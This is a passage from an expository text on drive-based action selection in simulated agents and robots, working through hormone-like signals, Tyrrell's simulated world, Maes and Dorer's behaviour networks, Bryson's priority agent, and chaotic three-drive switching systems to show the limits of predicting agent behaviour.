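Khan's agents can also reverse their priorities when their stores and view are the same, because their energy target can change. A stress signal, modelled on the hormone cortisol, rises when an agent's average deficit is larger than the average amount of resources it can see. Whenever the signal rises, the energy target falls by twice as much, down to a minimum of 0.5. When the signal is steady, the target slowly returns to 0.7.

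Suppose the same agent has energy at 0.4, social contact at 0.6 and nothing in view. If the stress signal rises by 0.06, the energy target falls from 0.7 to 0.58. The hunger deficit drops from 0.3 to 0.18, below the contact deficit of 0.2, so contact takes priority even though the agent has eaten nothing. With Khan's settings, this takes roughly 50 steps if the two stores stay constant, and an inspector can predict it by running the equations for the signal and the target forward together. An inspector who looked only at the energy store would expect the opposite, because in practice the store would be falling during those steps.

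A second signal, modelled on oxytocin, rises when agents groom each other and raises the threshold at which they become stressed. Suppose an agent's stress signal stays at 0.6. When the oxytocin-like signal is at 0.65, the stress threshold is 0.75, and the agent grooms its partner. After fifteen steps without grooming, the oxytocin-like signal has decayed to 0.5 and the threshold has dropped to about 0.55. The agent is now stressed and may attack a lower-ranking partner instead. Whether it attacks depends on a random draw, so the inspector can calculate only a probability.

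In the subtitle, Khan recommends learning to love "the noise", meaning variability in the surroundings rather than random numbers added to the urgencies. The two signals convert this variability, in particular a changing food supply and the behaviour of other agents, into new targets and thresholds. Khan tested the idea on groups of six agents in three worlds. The food supply stayed at four items in the first, went gradually from four to one and back in the second, and jumped between four and one every 2,000 steps in the third. Each combination of world and agent type had 24 runs of 30,000 steps.

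Agents with a moving energy target lived about 13 per cent longer on average than agents with fixed targets (range 0.3 to 26 per cent). Agents that also had the oxytocin-like signal lived about 29 per cent longer than those with fixed targets. The gaps were wider in more variable worlds. However, Khan's model includes no penalty for this adjustment, whereas constant adaptation causes wear and tear in living bodies.

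Khan also reports that the agents with both signals stayed closer to their targets. This is weaker evidence, because an agent can get closer to its target without being better fed if the target falls towards its current level. The survival figures don't have this problem, since they measure only how long an agent kept its energy above zero.

The food supply is the part of the noise that an inspector can easily predict, because it followed a fixed timetable. Anyone who had read the program could predict the exact step of every change. The agents didn't have the timetable, but in the world with sudden jumps, their energy targets still became less varied after the first 5,000 steps. For agents without the oxytocin-like signal, the entropy of the target (a measure of how many values it spreads over) fell from 4.4 to about 2.3 bits, which is like going from 21 equally likely values to 5. Khan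 takes this as a sign that the agents had found stable settings, but a target stuck near its minimum would produce a similar figure. Averages over whole groups also can't show when any single agent changed its priorities.

### Pleasure as a weight on the cue

Avila-Garcia and Cañamero (2005), in *Hormonal Modulation of Perception in Motivation-Based Action Selection Architectures*, had already put forward hormone-like signals as a second layer of control, which changes how strongly a robot responds to what it perceives. Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, used this idea to model pleasure in Nao, a small humanoid robot. Their formula is

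urgency = deficit × (1 + α × cue)

where α is the weight of the cue. The robot walked around an arena of 2 by 2 metres with red balls for food and green balls for drink, and a bigger ball in the camera image meant a stronger cue. Both deficits rose by 0.4 per second, and the robot "died" if either reached 100. A bite took 10 off the deficit and released about 16 units of a simulated pleasure hormone, which then decayed towards a background level of 10. Because α was a hundredth of the hormone level, it was 0.1 at rest and 0.26 just after a single bite.

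Suppose hunger is at 50 with a food cue of 1, and thirst is at 57 with no drink in view. At rest, hunger has an urgency of 55, so the robot looks for drink. If the robot has just taken a bite, hunger has an urgency of 63 and the robot goes on eating. The extra hormone halves every 3.3 seconds, so without another bite α falls to 0.14 after 6.6 seconds. The two urgencies are then equal (ignoring the small rise in both deficits), and the robot soon leaves to look for drink. An inspector can calculate all this with simple arithmetic, but needs the hormone level as well as the deficits and the camera image. Without the hormone level, the robot seems to make different choices in the same situation.

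The effect on survival was much harder to work out. Lewis and Cañamero compared the hormone with three fixed values of α. In an open arena with plenty of food and drink, no robot died in six minutes, and the higher the fixed weight, the smaller the deficits. They then put a box in the middle of the arena, with all the food on one side and all the drink on the other. Each condition had ten runs. Discomfort is an average that combines both deficits, with 100 for a dead robot:

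| Weight of the cue (α) | Deaths | Mean discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 65.7 |
| 0.35 | 2 | 52.8 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 50.6 |
| Set by the hormone | 5 | 61.9 |

With a low weight, the robot left each ball too early and died of a form of dithering. With the highest weight, it was the most comfortable on average, but it spent more time on the smaller of its two deficits, so the larger one came closer to 100. The difference between two deaths and four is too small to mean much on its own. The hormone did worse here than either of the higher fixed weights, though Lewis and Cañamero hadn't tuned it.

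The hormone did have one effect that no fixed weight could reproduce. A fixed weight that makes a robot persist with the food it is eating also makes it more likely to turn aside for food it doesn't need yet. With the hormone, the weight α was high just after a bite and low while the robot searched, so the robot persisted about as much as with a fixed weight of 0.35 but turned aside only about as often as with 0.1.

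In a third experiment, drink was scarce, with two green balls to six red ones. Some robots got an extra 40 units of hormone each time they drank, and others got it each time they ate, with no extra nutrition. Four of ten robots died without the extra pleasure, one with extra pleasure from drink and three with extra pleasure from food. Again, chance could easily explain these differences. But average discomfort fell from 57.6 to 50.1 with the extra pleasure from drink, and to 52.2 with the extra pleasure from food. Lewis and Cañamero had expected only the improvement from drink. Their explanation is that a robot that lingers over food becomes much thirstier than it is hungry, so when it finds drink it stays there longer too, and ends up consuming more of both.

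Two researchers wrote all the code for a robot with two deficits and one hormone, yet they got the direction of an effect wrong, or at least did not foresee it. Each choice was easy to calculate, but the average depended on hundreds of them. Later robot studies of compulsive behaviour suggest that this is common. In *A Robot Model of Stress-Induced Compulsive Behavior* (Lewis and Cañamero, 2019), a robot could develop compulsive "grooming" after a period of stress. Lewis, Fineberg and Cañamero (2019) write in *A Robot Model of OC-Spectrum Disorders* that their first experiments brought out features "not obvious simply from consideration of the model".

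### Two strong drives that release a weak one

Some reversals give control to a drive that observers had ignored. Suppose three drives have urgencies of A = 0.8, B = 0.75 and C = 0.2. A and B inhibit each other, and whatever urgency they have left inhibits C. No urgency can fall below zero.

1. A loses 0.75 to B and is left with 0.05.
2. B loses 0.8 to A and is left with 0.
3. C loses 0.05 to A and nothing to B, and is left with 0.15.

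C wins, although it started with a quarter of A's urgency. If B is removed, A stays at 0.8, C drops to zero and A wins. B's presence therefore determines whether A or C gets control, even though B doesn't come close to winning.

Under the example's rule, C wins whenever the gap between A and B is less than half of C, which here means less than 0.1. Suppose A stays at 0.8 while B rises from 0 to 1. A has control until B reaches 0.7, C has it until B reaches 0.9, and B has it after that. An inspector can calculate both turning points beforehand, but only by including all three drives. Comparing just the two strongest drives, which is enough under a plain winner-take-all rule, gives the wrong answer when B is between 0.7 and 0.9.

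The inspector also has to know the order of the program's subtractions. In the example, A and B change at the same moment. If the program updates A first and uses the new value to update B, A is left with 0.05 and B with 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.7, so B wins. If it updates B first, B is left with 0, A keeps 0.8 and A wins. If the program repeats the subtractions, each time starting from the original urgencies and using the rival's latest value, the values eventually settle with A at 0.8 and the other two at zero, whatever the order. A description such as "A and B inhibit each other, and both inhibit C" is true of all these programs, so it doesn't determine which drive wins.

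### Why a fighting bird might preen

Ethologists proposed a similar mechanism to explain displacement activities, which are acts that seem irrelevant to what a real animal is doing. For example, songbirds sometimes clean their feathers, eat or drink in the middle of a fight or courtship. *A modest proposal* (Maestripieri, Schino and colleagues, 1992) reviews these activities, which Tinbergen and Kortlandt had drawn attention to in 1940. Tinbergen thought that conflict builds up tension and that the irrelevant act releases it. Under the rival disinhibition hypothesis, two conflicting drives suppress each other and so stop suppressing a third.

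Van Iersel and Bol (1958), in *Preening of Two Tern Species*, made the main case for disinhibition. They watched terns that had reason both to stay on their eggs and to flee, or both to attack and to flee. Strong brooding normally prevented preening, but the birds preened when the two conflicting drives were close enough in strength, a state they called "effective equality". This matches the middle of the example, in which a bird that is growing more alarmed would brood, then preen, then fly off.

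Rain made the terns preen more in every situation, including conflicts, which supports the hypothesis. This is expected if the third drive is an ordinary preening drive, because raising C from 0.2 to 0.3 lets it win with a gap of up to 0.15 instead of 0.1. Maestripieri and colleagues cite a similar result for displacement feeding, which depends on how long the animal has gone without food. If the act were only an outlet for tension, it would not be obvious why wet feathers or an empty stomach should matter. The terns' displacement preening also contained an unusually large share of movements that need little motivation, such as head-shaking, which fits a weak drive that has only just gained control.

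Other findings fit less well. Displacement preening was generally more frequent and more intense when both conflicting drives were strong. Subtraction doesn't explain this, since urgencies of 1.8 and 1.75 leave C with the same 0.15 as 0.8 and 0.75. Van Iersel and Bol replied that strong drives are more often effectively equal, which may be true but looks like an assumption made to save the hypothesis. Displacement also occurs when something physically blocks an animal or denies it a reward, and a second drive is hard to find in those cases. Maestripieri and colleagues describe a study in which male macaques showed more displacement activities when their female partner was around ovulation, though nobody could identify a conflict.

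Delius, in *Irrelevant behaviour, information processing and arousal homeostasis*, raised a different objection, that none of the theories explained why certain acts turn up so often. Delius stimulated 202 sites in the brains of gulls with weak electric currents. Sites that produced preening also tended to produce pecking, yawning, squatting and sometimes sleep, and two sleep-inducing drugs had much the same effect. Delius concluded that preening belongs to a system that calms the animal down, and that conflict switches this system on by raising arousal. This explains why a gull in conflict preens and why some animals in conflict fall asleep. It also fits what Maestripieri and colleagues report about monkeys, which scratch more after a drug that causes anxiety and less after one that relieves it. The drug results don't exclude disinhibition, though, because a drug that reduces fear would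 also upset the balance between fear and whatever opposes it.

The dispute has never really been settled. In *Abnormal patterns of displacement activities*, Anselme (2008) reviews the theories from 1950 to 1970, finds that they contradict each other on several points, and proposes that conflict interferes with the animal's attention. Part of the difficulty is that observers have to infer a tern's urges to brood and to flee from its behaviour, which is also what they are trying to explain. In a simulated tern, an inspector could read the three urgencies and check whether the program contains the subtractions.

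## What happened when agents with many drives were tested in one simulated world?

Ethologists and AI researchers had proposed many theories of action selection but had few ways to test them. For his doctoral thesis in Edinburgh, *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, Toby Tyrrell (1993) simulated a small male animal in a dangerous world. Its life was more complex than that of a tern that has to brood, flee or preen. Tyrrell gave the animal one selection mechanism after another and counted how often it mated before it died.

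The world is a grid of 25 by 25 squares, with food, water, vegetation, hazards and other animals in random places. A day lasts 500 steps, and the animal can live for ten days at most. At each step it takes one of 35 actions, such as drinking, freezing or running north. To mate, it has to find a female and court her first, and an unreceptive female attacks it. Tyrrell split this life into 13 sub-problems and used a drive-based agent to estimate how much time the twelve that concern survival need:

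| Sub-problem | Share of time needed (%) |
|---|---|
| Sleeping in the den at night | 33 |
| Avoiding predators, looking out for them and staying near cover | 30 |
| Getting water | 15 |
| Getting food (fat, carbohydrate and protein) | 10 |
| Keeping its temperature right | 5 |
| Avoiding hazards such as cliffs and bogs | 5 |
| Keeping out of the way of other animals | 5 |
| Not getting lost | 4 |
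| Cleaning itself | 2 |
| Staying away from the edge of the world | 0 |

Survival alone would take 109 per cent of the agent's time, and the agent mated most when it spent about 14 per cent of its time on reproduction. It always has to neglect some need unless one action can serve two.

The animal also has poor information. It can never see further than three squares, and at night it sees nothing outside its own square. In one of Tyrrell's examples, an animal that looks at a predator through vegetation has a 26 per cent chance of perceiving it correctly. Otherwise it may see nothing or something else. It also sometimes sees a predator where there is none. Each move adds a small error to its estimate of its position, until it recognises a familiar place. One action in a hundred goes wrong. Some food is poisonous, and the effects can appear hundreds of steps later.

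Tyrrell could stop the program at any step and read every variable in a debugger, including those the animal couldn't see. He also kept a log from which he could rebuild the same world and replay the same random events. He still thought people could not accurately predict how such an agent would behave. He compared the agent's behavior to air flowing over a wing, which is also too complex to predict by thought alone.

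### The mechanisms

The simplest mechanism was the drive model, which gives each sub-problem an urgency and acts on the most urgent one. Tyrrell also tested a model by the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, in which an urge builds up like water behind a valve and drains only when the animal performs the matching behaviour. Such an urge can grow even while the animal's internal state stays the same. A third mechanism was a decision hierarchy, which chooses a general activity first and then one of its parts.

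The roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton had designed a hierarchy in which every drive passes its preferences down to the individual actions, and only the actions compete. Suppose food lies to the north and water to the west. Hunger gives 0.6 to a step north and 0.5 to a step north-west, while thirst gives 0.55 to a step west and 0.45 to a step north-west. An animal that follows only its strongest drive goes north, but if the preferences are added, north-west wins with a total of 0.95 and the animal gets closer to both food and water. Tyrrell extended this design, which he called a free-flow hierarchy. He added penalties for distant or uncertain rewards, and replaced addition with a rule that treats the strongest preference for an action separately from the strongest preference against it.

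The most unusual mechanism was the behaviour network of the AI researcher Pattie Maes. It has no separate part that ranks the drives. Its units are behaviours such as "drink" and "approach water", each with an activation level and three lists: the conditions it needs, the conditions it is likely to make true and the conditions it is likely to make false. At each step, the network goes through this loop:

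1. Every condition that is true excites the behaviours that need it.
2. Every active drive excites the behaviours that would satisfy it and inhibits those that would work against it.
3. The behaviours then affect one another. A behaviour that lacks a condition excites those that could supply it. A behaviour that can already run excites those it would make possible. Any behaviour also inhibits those that would destroy a condition it needs.
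4. The strongest behaviour runs, provided that its conditions are all true and its activation is above a threshold. If no behaviour qualifies, the threshold falls by a tenth and the loop repeats, with the new activation added to the old.
5. After a behaviour has run, its activation returns to zero, and the network rescales the others to keep the average constant.

Five parameters apply to the whole network: the average activation, the starting threshold, and the weights of the situation, the drives and the inhibition.

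An agent is standing at some food with water in view. Its hunger is 0.4 and its thirst is 0.6. The weights are 0.2 for the situation, 1 for the drives and 0.5 for inhibition, and all activations start at zero. Eating gets 0.4 from hunger and 0.2 from the situation, for a total of 0.6. Drinking gets 0.6 from thirst but can't run yet. Approaching the water gets 0.2 from the situation and 0.6 from drinking, but eating inhibits it by 0.3 because approaching the water would take the agent away from the food. Its total is 0.5.

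With a starting threshold of 0.55, only eating qualifies, so the agent eats. With a starting threshold of 0.7, neither behaviour qualifies, so the threshold drops to 0.63 and activation flows again. Eating and drinking are then both at 1.2, and approaching the water is at 0.5 + 0.2 + 1.2 − 0.6 = 1.3, so the agent leaves the food. (These sums omit the small amount of activation that approaching the water passes to drinking, which doesn't change either result.) The agent's needs and surroundings are identical in both cases. Lowering the inhibition weight to 0.2 also makes the agent leave, even with a starting threshold of 0.55. An inspector can calculate each outcome on paper, but knowing that thirst is greater than hunger is not enough to predict it.

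### Why Maes's network did badly

The drive model mated 6.44 times on average over 10,000 lives. When Bryson reran Tyrrell's code for *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Tyrrell's extended free-flow hierarchy scored 8.09 in the standard world. Maes's network did far worse. Bryson also tested an animal that only pursued mates. It lived less than half a day on average but scored slightly more than 2.0, beating Tyrrell's best version of Maes's network.

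Tyrrell (1994) traced the failures to central parts of the design in *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection*. Dorer describes three of the criticisms in *Behavior Networks for Continuous Domains using Situation-Dependent Motivations*.

The network tends to select preparatory steps over actions that would satisfy a drive immediately. Suppose a hungry animal is standing next to fruit and sees cereal a few squares away. Eating the cereal isn't possible yet, so it excites walking to the cereal. Walking is possible, so it excites eating the cereal in return. This loop can raise the activation of walking above that of eating the fruit, even though the fruit would satisfy the same hunger at once.

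The network also divides activation among the behaviours that could achieve the same thing, so an animal can neglect a severe need because it has several ways to satisfy it. If hunger is 0.9 and the animal has three ways of eating, each gets 0.3. If thirst is 0.4 and it has only one way of drinking, drinking gets 0.4 and wins.

Removing the division causes a different fault, in which a behaviour that prepares for all three ways of eating receives 0.9 from each, as if it served three separate needs.

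Each fault can be derived from Maes's published rules in a few lines of arithmetic. But Tyrrell found deficiencies by running the network and explained them afterwards, which is the order he recommended. He compared his simulated world to a canary in a coal mine. A low score is a warning, and someone still has to find out whether the mechanism or a quirk of the simulation caused it.

The lack of a hierarchy can't fully explain the low score, because the drive model is barely a hierarchy and scored more than three times as much. Maes's sensors may also have lowered the score. They register only whether a condition is true or false, and Tyrrell concluded that a good mechanism needs graded information. Maes might also have tuned the network better than Tyrrell did.

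### Dorer's repairs

Dorer kept spreading activation but changed how it spreads. Dorer's version tracks each behaviour's activation separately for each goal and counts only the strongest path from that goal. Three paths from hunger therefore no longer count as three needs, and the division is unnecessary. This version also allows conditions to be partly true and goals to matter more in some situations than in others.

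These changes allowed Dorer to prove that activation always settles if the situation stays the same. Every link passes on only a fraction of what it receives, so activation that goes round in a circle fades. If each link passes on at most 0.8, a loop of two links returns at most 0.64 of the activation that enters it, and less than 7 per cent is left after six rounds. The behaviour with the strongest direct link to a goal reaches a constant value first, and the behaviours that depend on it can then settle one after another. Dorer knew of no such proof for Maes's original, and one of the variants Tyrrell had tried could oscillate.

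A settled network is easier to predict because an inspector can calculate the final activations for a given situation without following every fluctuation. The proof doesn't cover what happens after the agent acts, because the action changes the situation.

Dorer tested the networks in simulated football, with two players on each side and 30 games per comparison. With both networks tuned and limited to true-or-false conditions, the repaired one scored 7.8 goals a game and Maes's scored 6.3. This difference (p = 0.03) did not meet the significance level of 0.01 that Dorer had set. With partly true conditions and goals that depended on the situation, the result was a much clearer 10.9 to 4.2.

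Maes's network also switched behaviour more, 1,105 times on average compared with 546 for the repaired network. This is partly because Maes's network sets a behaviour's activation to zero as soon as it has run, which makes the agent less likely to continue what it is doing.

To tune the networks, Dorer tried eleven values of each parameter, played 25 games with each value, and repeated the process because the best value of one parameter depended on the others. A wide range of weights for the goals gave good scores. The best weight for excitation from the situation was zero, so Dorer left this excitation out, although Maes had included it to make the network respond quickly to its surroundings.

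The repaired network became the basis of a robot football team. In *The magmaFreiburg Soccer Team*, Dorer describes the team as very successful in competition. *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* describes another extension, for worlds with many objects or places that the agent has to tell apart.

### Networks that reach their goals in any order

Football may simply suit behaviour networks. In *When Are Behaviour Networks Well-Behaved?* (2004), Nebel and Lierler write that it seems impossible in general to predict when such networks will behave well. They therefore looked for conditions under which a network must reach its goals whatever the details of action selection, and called such networks goal converging. In an earlier version, *Goal-Converging Behavior Networks and Self-Solving Planning Domains* (2003), they showed that the networks used by several robot football teams have this property.

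In the simplest case, the world has a finite number of states and actions always work. For every possible selection rule to reach the goal, some behaviour must always be able to run until the agent gets there, and no series of behaviours may return the agent to an earlier state. Every action then leads to a new state, and because the number of states is finite, the agent eventually reaches the goal. A robot that must find the ball, get to it and shoot might meet these conditions if no step undoes an earlier one. The designer could then pick the steps at random and the robot would still shoot.

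A bad choice can leave the agent stuck if there is a dead end, and the agent may repeat the same steps forever if there is a loop. The food-and-water agent has a loop, because it could walk back and forth without ever eating. A good selection rule avoids this, but the inspector then has to examine the rule and its numbers, which goal convergence would have made unnecessary.

Tyrrell's animal is even further from meeting these conditions. Its hunger comes back after every meal, its actions sometimes fail, and a predator can end the run at any moment. The guarantee for football players therefore gives little reason to expect the same kind of network to keep this animal alive.

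### A simpler agent in the same world

Many researchers in the 1990s thought that an agent in a fast-changing world should keep all its drives and senses active all the time. Tyrrell considered his free-flow hierarchy nearly optimal for this reason. Bryson suspected that an agent could do better by ignoring much of the information available to it, because a simpler design is easier to get right.

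Bryson's agent works through a list of priorities. At each step it starts from the top and attends to the first item that applies:

1. If there is a predator, freeze, run away or watch it.
2. If there is a mate, pursue, court or mate with her.
3. If it is getting late, go home.
4. Look around for predators.
5. In the daytime, use any resource that is needed and available, or move on.
6. At night, sleep in the den.

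After the agent has acted on item 3 or 4, it skips that item for at least five cycles so that it can act on lower ones. Each item starts a short plan with its own priorities, and the agent follows only one branch at a time. It therefore can't consider most of the compromises that an agent using the free-flow hierarchy considers.

The first complete version scored only about 65 per cent as much as Tyrrell's hierarchy. Bryson then watched the animal step by step and found several faults. Predators resembling big cats often killed it when it froze in place, so Bryson stopped it from freezing when they were near. It stayed too close to shelter, so Bryson made shelter less attractive. It then explored so far that it sometimes couldn't find its den at nightfall, so Bryson added a rule that sent it towards home when it was getting lost. It also ran into cliffs and other animals while chasing mates.

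Bryson had written every one of these rules, and the fix for the second fault caused the third. In hindsight, it isn't surprising that an animal that cares less about shelter wanders further. But foreseeing it would have required noticing that the attraction of shelter also helped keep the animal near its den, an effect it wasn't meant to have.

Other problems depended on numerical thresholds. An animal that reacted to every suspected predator kept interrupting its mating for false alarms, while one that reacted too little died early. Bryson tried random values for six thresholds over 4,400 runs. A linear regression on the results didn't help, because the thresholds affected the score neither linearly nor independently. Bryson then took the sets of thresholds from the best few runs and tested each set in 800 more runs. The best set raised the average score by 25 per cent.

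The agent now beat Tyrrell's in all but one of the four versions of the world he had created. The exception was the version that changed the costs and risks of actions. Bryson read its code, concluded that the animal was wasting time on grazing, and changed the plan again. Bryson also ran a second set of tests with much less food. These are the average numbers of matings:

| World | Bryson, normal food | Tyrrell, normal food | Bryson, scarce food | Tyrrell, scarce food |
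|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Changed perception | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Worse navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Changed actions | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

With normal food, Bryson's agent averaged 8.5 over the four worlds and Tyrrell's averaged 8.3, an overall difference that Bryson didn't find significant. The differences within each world are significant, but they don't all favor the same agent. Bryson had also worked on the agent until it beat a known target, so the tests with scarce food are probably fairer. In those tests, Bryson's agent did much better than Tyrrell's in three of the worlds but still lost in the fourth.

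One odd result in the table is that, where navigation was worse, Bryson's agent mated more often when food was scarce than when it was plentiful. Perhaps it spent less time grazing, as Bryson had suspected in the other world, but the result would be hard to guess from a list of priorities in which mating already comes before eating.

Bryson's agent was also much smaller than Tyrrell's hierarchy. It had 26 thresholds, 20 of which took one of four standard values. Tyrrell's hierarchy had 264 weights, 75 of them other than 1 or −1. The smaller size makes Bryson's agent easier to read and repair, though Bryson still needed thousands of runs to find good values for six numbers.

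### What the designers could foresee

Neither Tyrrell nor Bryson set out to test their own predictions, so we can't calculate a success rate. Tyrrell did predict one ranking broadly correctly. He made ten more versions of the drive model, adding more random noise to the urgencies each time, and expected the score to fall as the noise increased. His results confirmed that scores in the simulated world reflected the quality of an agent's choices. This prediction was easy because the versions differed only in their amount of noise. His view that the free-flow hierarchy was nearly optimal was much harder to justify, since Bryson's agent beat it in the standard world without monitoring everything.

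Even a correct forecast of the average score is of little use for predicting a single life. The drive model's scores had a standard deviation of about 6.4 (variance 41.19), as large as the mean. Tyrrell calculated that he needed about 1,500 lives to measure the average to within 5 per cent. Much of the variation in scores comes from the world. In some layouts, for example, most of the water is so far from the den that hardly any animal could get enough.

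In a small world, one can calculate the best action by working backwards from the end. Tyrrell gives the example of an animal that can reach a state worth 12 matings or one worth 3. An action with a 70 per cent chance of reaching the better state is worth 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 3 = 9.3, and one with a 40 per cent chance is worth 6.6. The same method then gives the values one step earlier, and so on back to the present. Tyrrell's simulated world had far too many states for this, and he couldn't accurately calculate the chances of moving between them.

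Tyrrell also tried to find good parameters by artificial evolution, but gave up after using a great deal of time and computing power. Luck obscured the differences between good and bad settings, and some mechanisms had several hundred parameters. The parameters also depended on one another. The right urgency for an empty stomach depends on the urgency of dirty fur and of a nearby predator, so a designer who doubles the urgencies of ten drives has to double the others to keep the balance. He eventually set the parameters by hand, watched what the animal did and adjusted them.

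## How far ahead can exact rules predict an agent with three drives?

Tyrrell's animal lived in a world full of chance events, so it is hard to tell how much of its unpredictability came from its drives. A much simpler system has no randomness, sensors or surroundings, and its rules fit into two sentences, but nobody can predict far ahead in what order it will serve its needs.

*Periodicity and chaos from switched flow systems* (Chase, Serrano and Ramadge, 1993) analyses what engineers call a switched arrival system as a model of certain aspects of manufacturing. Several tanks drain at constant rates while one server fills a single tank. When another tank runs empty, the server switches to it.

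The parts of Chase and colleagues' model match those of an agent with drives well, though they did not make this comparison themselves. The tanks are reserves, such as energy, water and warmth. The server is the agent's body, which can replenish only one reserve at a time. A drive takes control when its reserve runs out and keeps control until another runs out, which is a strict form of latching. Katzorke and Pikovsky (2000), in *Chaos and Complexity in a Simple Model of Production Dynamics*, point out that "empty" need not mean zero, because one can measure each tank from any reference level. An empty reserve can therefore represent an alarm level, set above the level at which the agent dies.

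The server has to pour in exactly as much as the tanks lose in total. Otherwise the levels rise or fall on average, and the agent eventually overflows or starves. When inflow and drain balance, the total level never changes, so we can set it to 1.

With two tanks, the server alternates between them forever, because while it fills one, only the other can run empty. With three tanks, two are draining at any moment and either may run empty first, which is enough to make the system chaotic.

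### How each switch doubles an error

Suppose an agent has three drives whose reserves each drain at a rate of 1/3, and it restores one reserve at a time at a rate of 1. Drive 1's reserve has just run out, so the agent is serving drive 1. Drive 2 has a reserve of *a*, which is less than one half, and drive 3 has the remaining 1 − *a*.

1. Drive 2 has the smaller reserve, so it runs out first, after a time of 3*a*.
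2. Meanwhile drive 1 gains 1 and loses 1/3 per unit of time. Its reserve rises to 3*a* × 2/3 = 2*a*.
3. Drive 3 loses as much as drive 2 did, so its reserve falls to 1 − 2*a*.

The agent now turns to drive 2, and the reserves are 2*a*, 0 and 1 − 2*a*. If *a* is greater than one half, drive 3 runs out first, and the reserves become 2 − 2*a*, 2*a* − 1 and 0. In both cases a small error in *a* is twice as large after the switch. The same calculation applies to every later switch, with the drives renumbered.

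The table shows the reserves of drives 1, 2 and 3 at the start of each service for two agents, one starting with *a* = 0.300 and the other with *a* = 0.301.

| Service | Drive served | Reserves from 0.300 | Reserves from 0.301 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0.300, 0.700 | 0, 0.301, 0.699 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.600, 0, 0.400 | 0.602, 0, 0.398 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.200, 0.800, 0 | 0.204, 0.796, 0 | 0.004 |
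| 4 | 1 | 0, 0.600, 0.400 | 0, 0.592, 0.408 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.800, 0.200, 0 | 0.816, 0.184, 0 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.600, 0, 0.400 | 0.632, 0, 0.368 | 0.032 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.200, 0.800, 0 | 0.264, 0.736, 0 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 1 | 0, 0.600, 0.400 | 0, 0.472, 0.528 | 0.128 |
| 9 | 3 or 2 | 0.800, 0.200, 0 | 0.944, 0, 0.056 | |

At the eighth service, the reserve of drive 2 is above one half in the first run and below it in the second. The first agent therefore serves drive 3 next, and the second serves drive 2. From then on, a forecast based on one run can't be relied on to predict the other.

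The first run is periodic, repeating the order 2, 3, 1, 3 forever after its first service. The pattern is unstable, because any agent that starts close to 0.300 but not exactly at it will drift away at the same doubling rate.

### Ten switches or twenty

The forecast horizon is the number of switches an inspector can predict, given how accurately they have measured the reserves. Each switch has two possible outcomes, depending on which of the two draining reserves runs out first, so ten switches have 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes. A measurement accurate to one part in a thousand distinguishes about a thousand cases, so the inspector can predict at most about ten switches from it. With a measurement accurate to one part in a million, the inspector can predict about twenty.

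If the reading is off by 0.001, every forecast fails by the tenth choice, and many fail sooner. From a random starting point, there is an 87 per cent chance that the first seven predicted choices are all correct, and a 49 per cent chance that the first nine are. The forecast in the table failed at the eighth choice.

Measuring the reserves more precisely extends the forecast very little. Each extra decimal place adds 3.3 switches, so predicting a hundred switches takes thirty decimal places. If the reserves were a litre of water, counting every molecule would make only about 85 switches predictable.

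Chaos prevents long forecasts, but an inspector can keep making short ones by taking new readings. Just after a switch, the inspector can usually tell from even a rough reading which reserve will run out next.

The horizon also depends on the reading being inexact. An inspector of a simulated agent can copy the stored numbers exactly and run them through the same program, which gives the right order for as long as the inspector keeps computing. For some fully specified systems, no general procedure can answer certain questions about the future, but that is a different obstacle from chaos. The inspector must copy the number actually stored, because the usual 64-bit format can't hold exactly 0.3 and stores a nearby fraction with a denominator of 2⁵⁴. Each switch halves the denominator. If the program adds no further rounding, the 53rd switch leaves two reserves at exactly one half, and both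 then run out together. Someone working on paper with exactly 0.3 would expect the order 2, 3, 1, 3 to continue.

### What stays predictable

Chase, Serrano and Ramadge (1990) had already noted in *Interesting examples of supervised continuous variable systems* that the chaotic system has regular statistics. The share of time each drive gets is the easiest of these to derive, using the same kind of argument that gave the hunger-and-thirst agent's share of eating.

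Suppose the three drives account for 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the total drain. Each reserve gains 1 per unit of service and always stays between 0 and 1, so the drives must get the same shares of the service in the long run. After 1,000 units of time, each share is within a tenth of a percentage point of its long-run value. This holds for every run that doesn't get stuck in a tie.

In the periodic run from 0.300, drive 3 gets two of every four services, but each of its services lasts 0.6, while those of drives 1 and 2 last 1.2, so each drive gets a third of the time.

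The number of services each drive gets is also predictable, but only for typical runs. Schürmann and Hoffmann (1995), in *The entropy of 'strange' billiards inside n-simplexes*, proved that a drive with a share ρ of the total drain gets services in proportion to ρ(1 − ρ). With drains of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, that gives about 40, 34 and 26 per cent of the services. The drive with the largest drain gets half the time but only about 40 per cent of the services, so its visits are longer on average.

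With equal drains, the reserve *a* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 in the long run. The average service lasts 0.75, and about one in fifteen is shorter than 0.1. An inspector can predict about how many of these short services will occur in a year, but not whether the fiftieth service from now will be short.

### Unequal drains and more drives

Three equal drives might look like a special case, but unequal drains don't remove the chaos. Let the drains be ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃. If the agent is serving drive 1 and drive 2 runs out next, a small error gets multiplied by

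(ρ₂ + ρ₃) / ρ₂

This is the combined drain of the two unserved drives divided by the drain of the one that runs out. It equals 2 when the drains are equal and is always greater than 1, so the errors don't shrink at any drain rates.

Schürmann and Hoffmann also found a formula for the average number of yes-or-no answers that a forecaster needs for each further switch. With ρᵢ as the share of drive *i* in the total drain, it is

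*h* = Σ ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ) log₂[(1 − ρᵢ)/ρᵢ] / Σ ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ)

For three equal drives, *h* is 1, so an error doubles with each switch, as before. For drains of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, *h* is 0.93, so an error grows by a factor of about 1.9 per switch, and a reading accurate to one part in a thousand gives a horizon closer to eleven switches. Even drains of 80, 10 and 10 per cent extend the horizon only to thirteen or fourteen switches.

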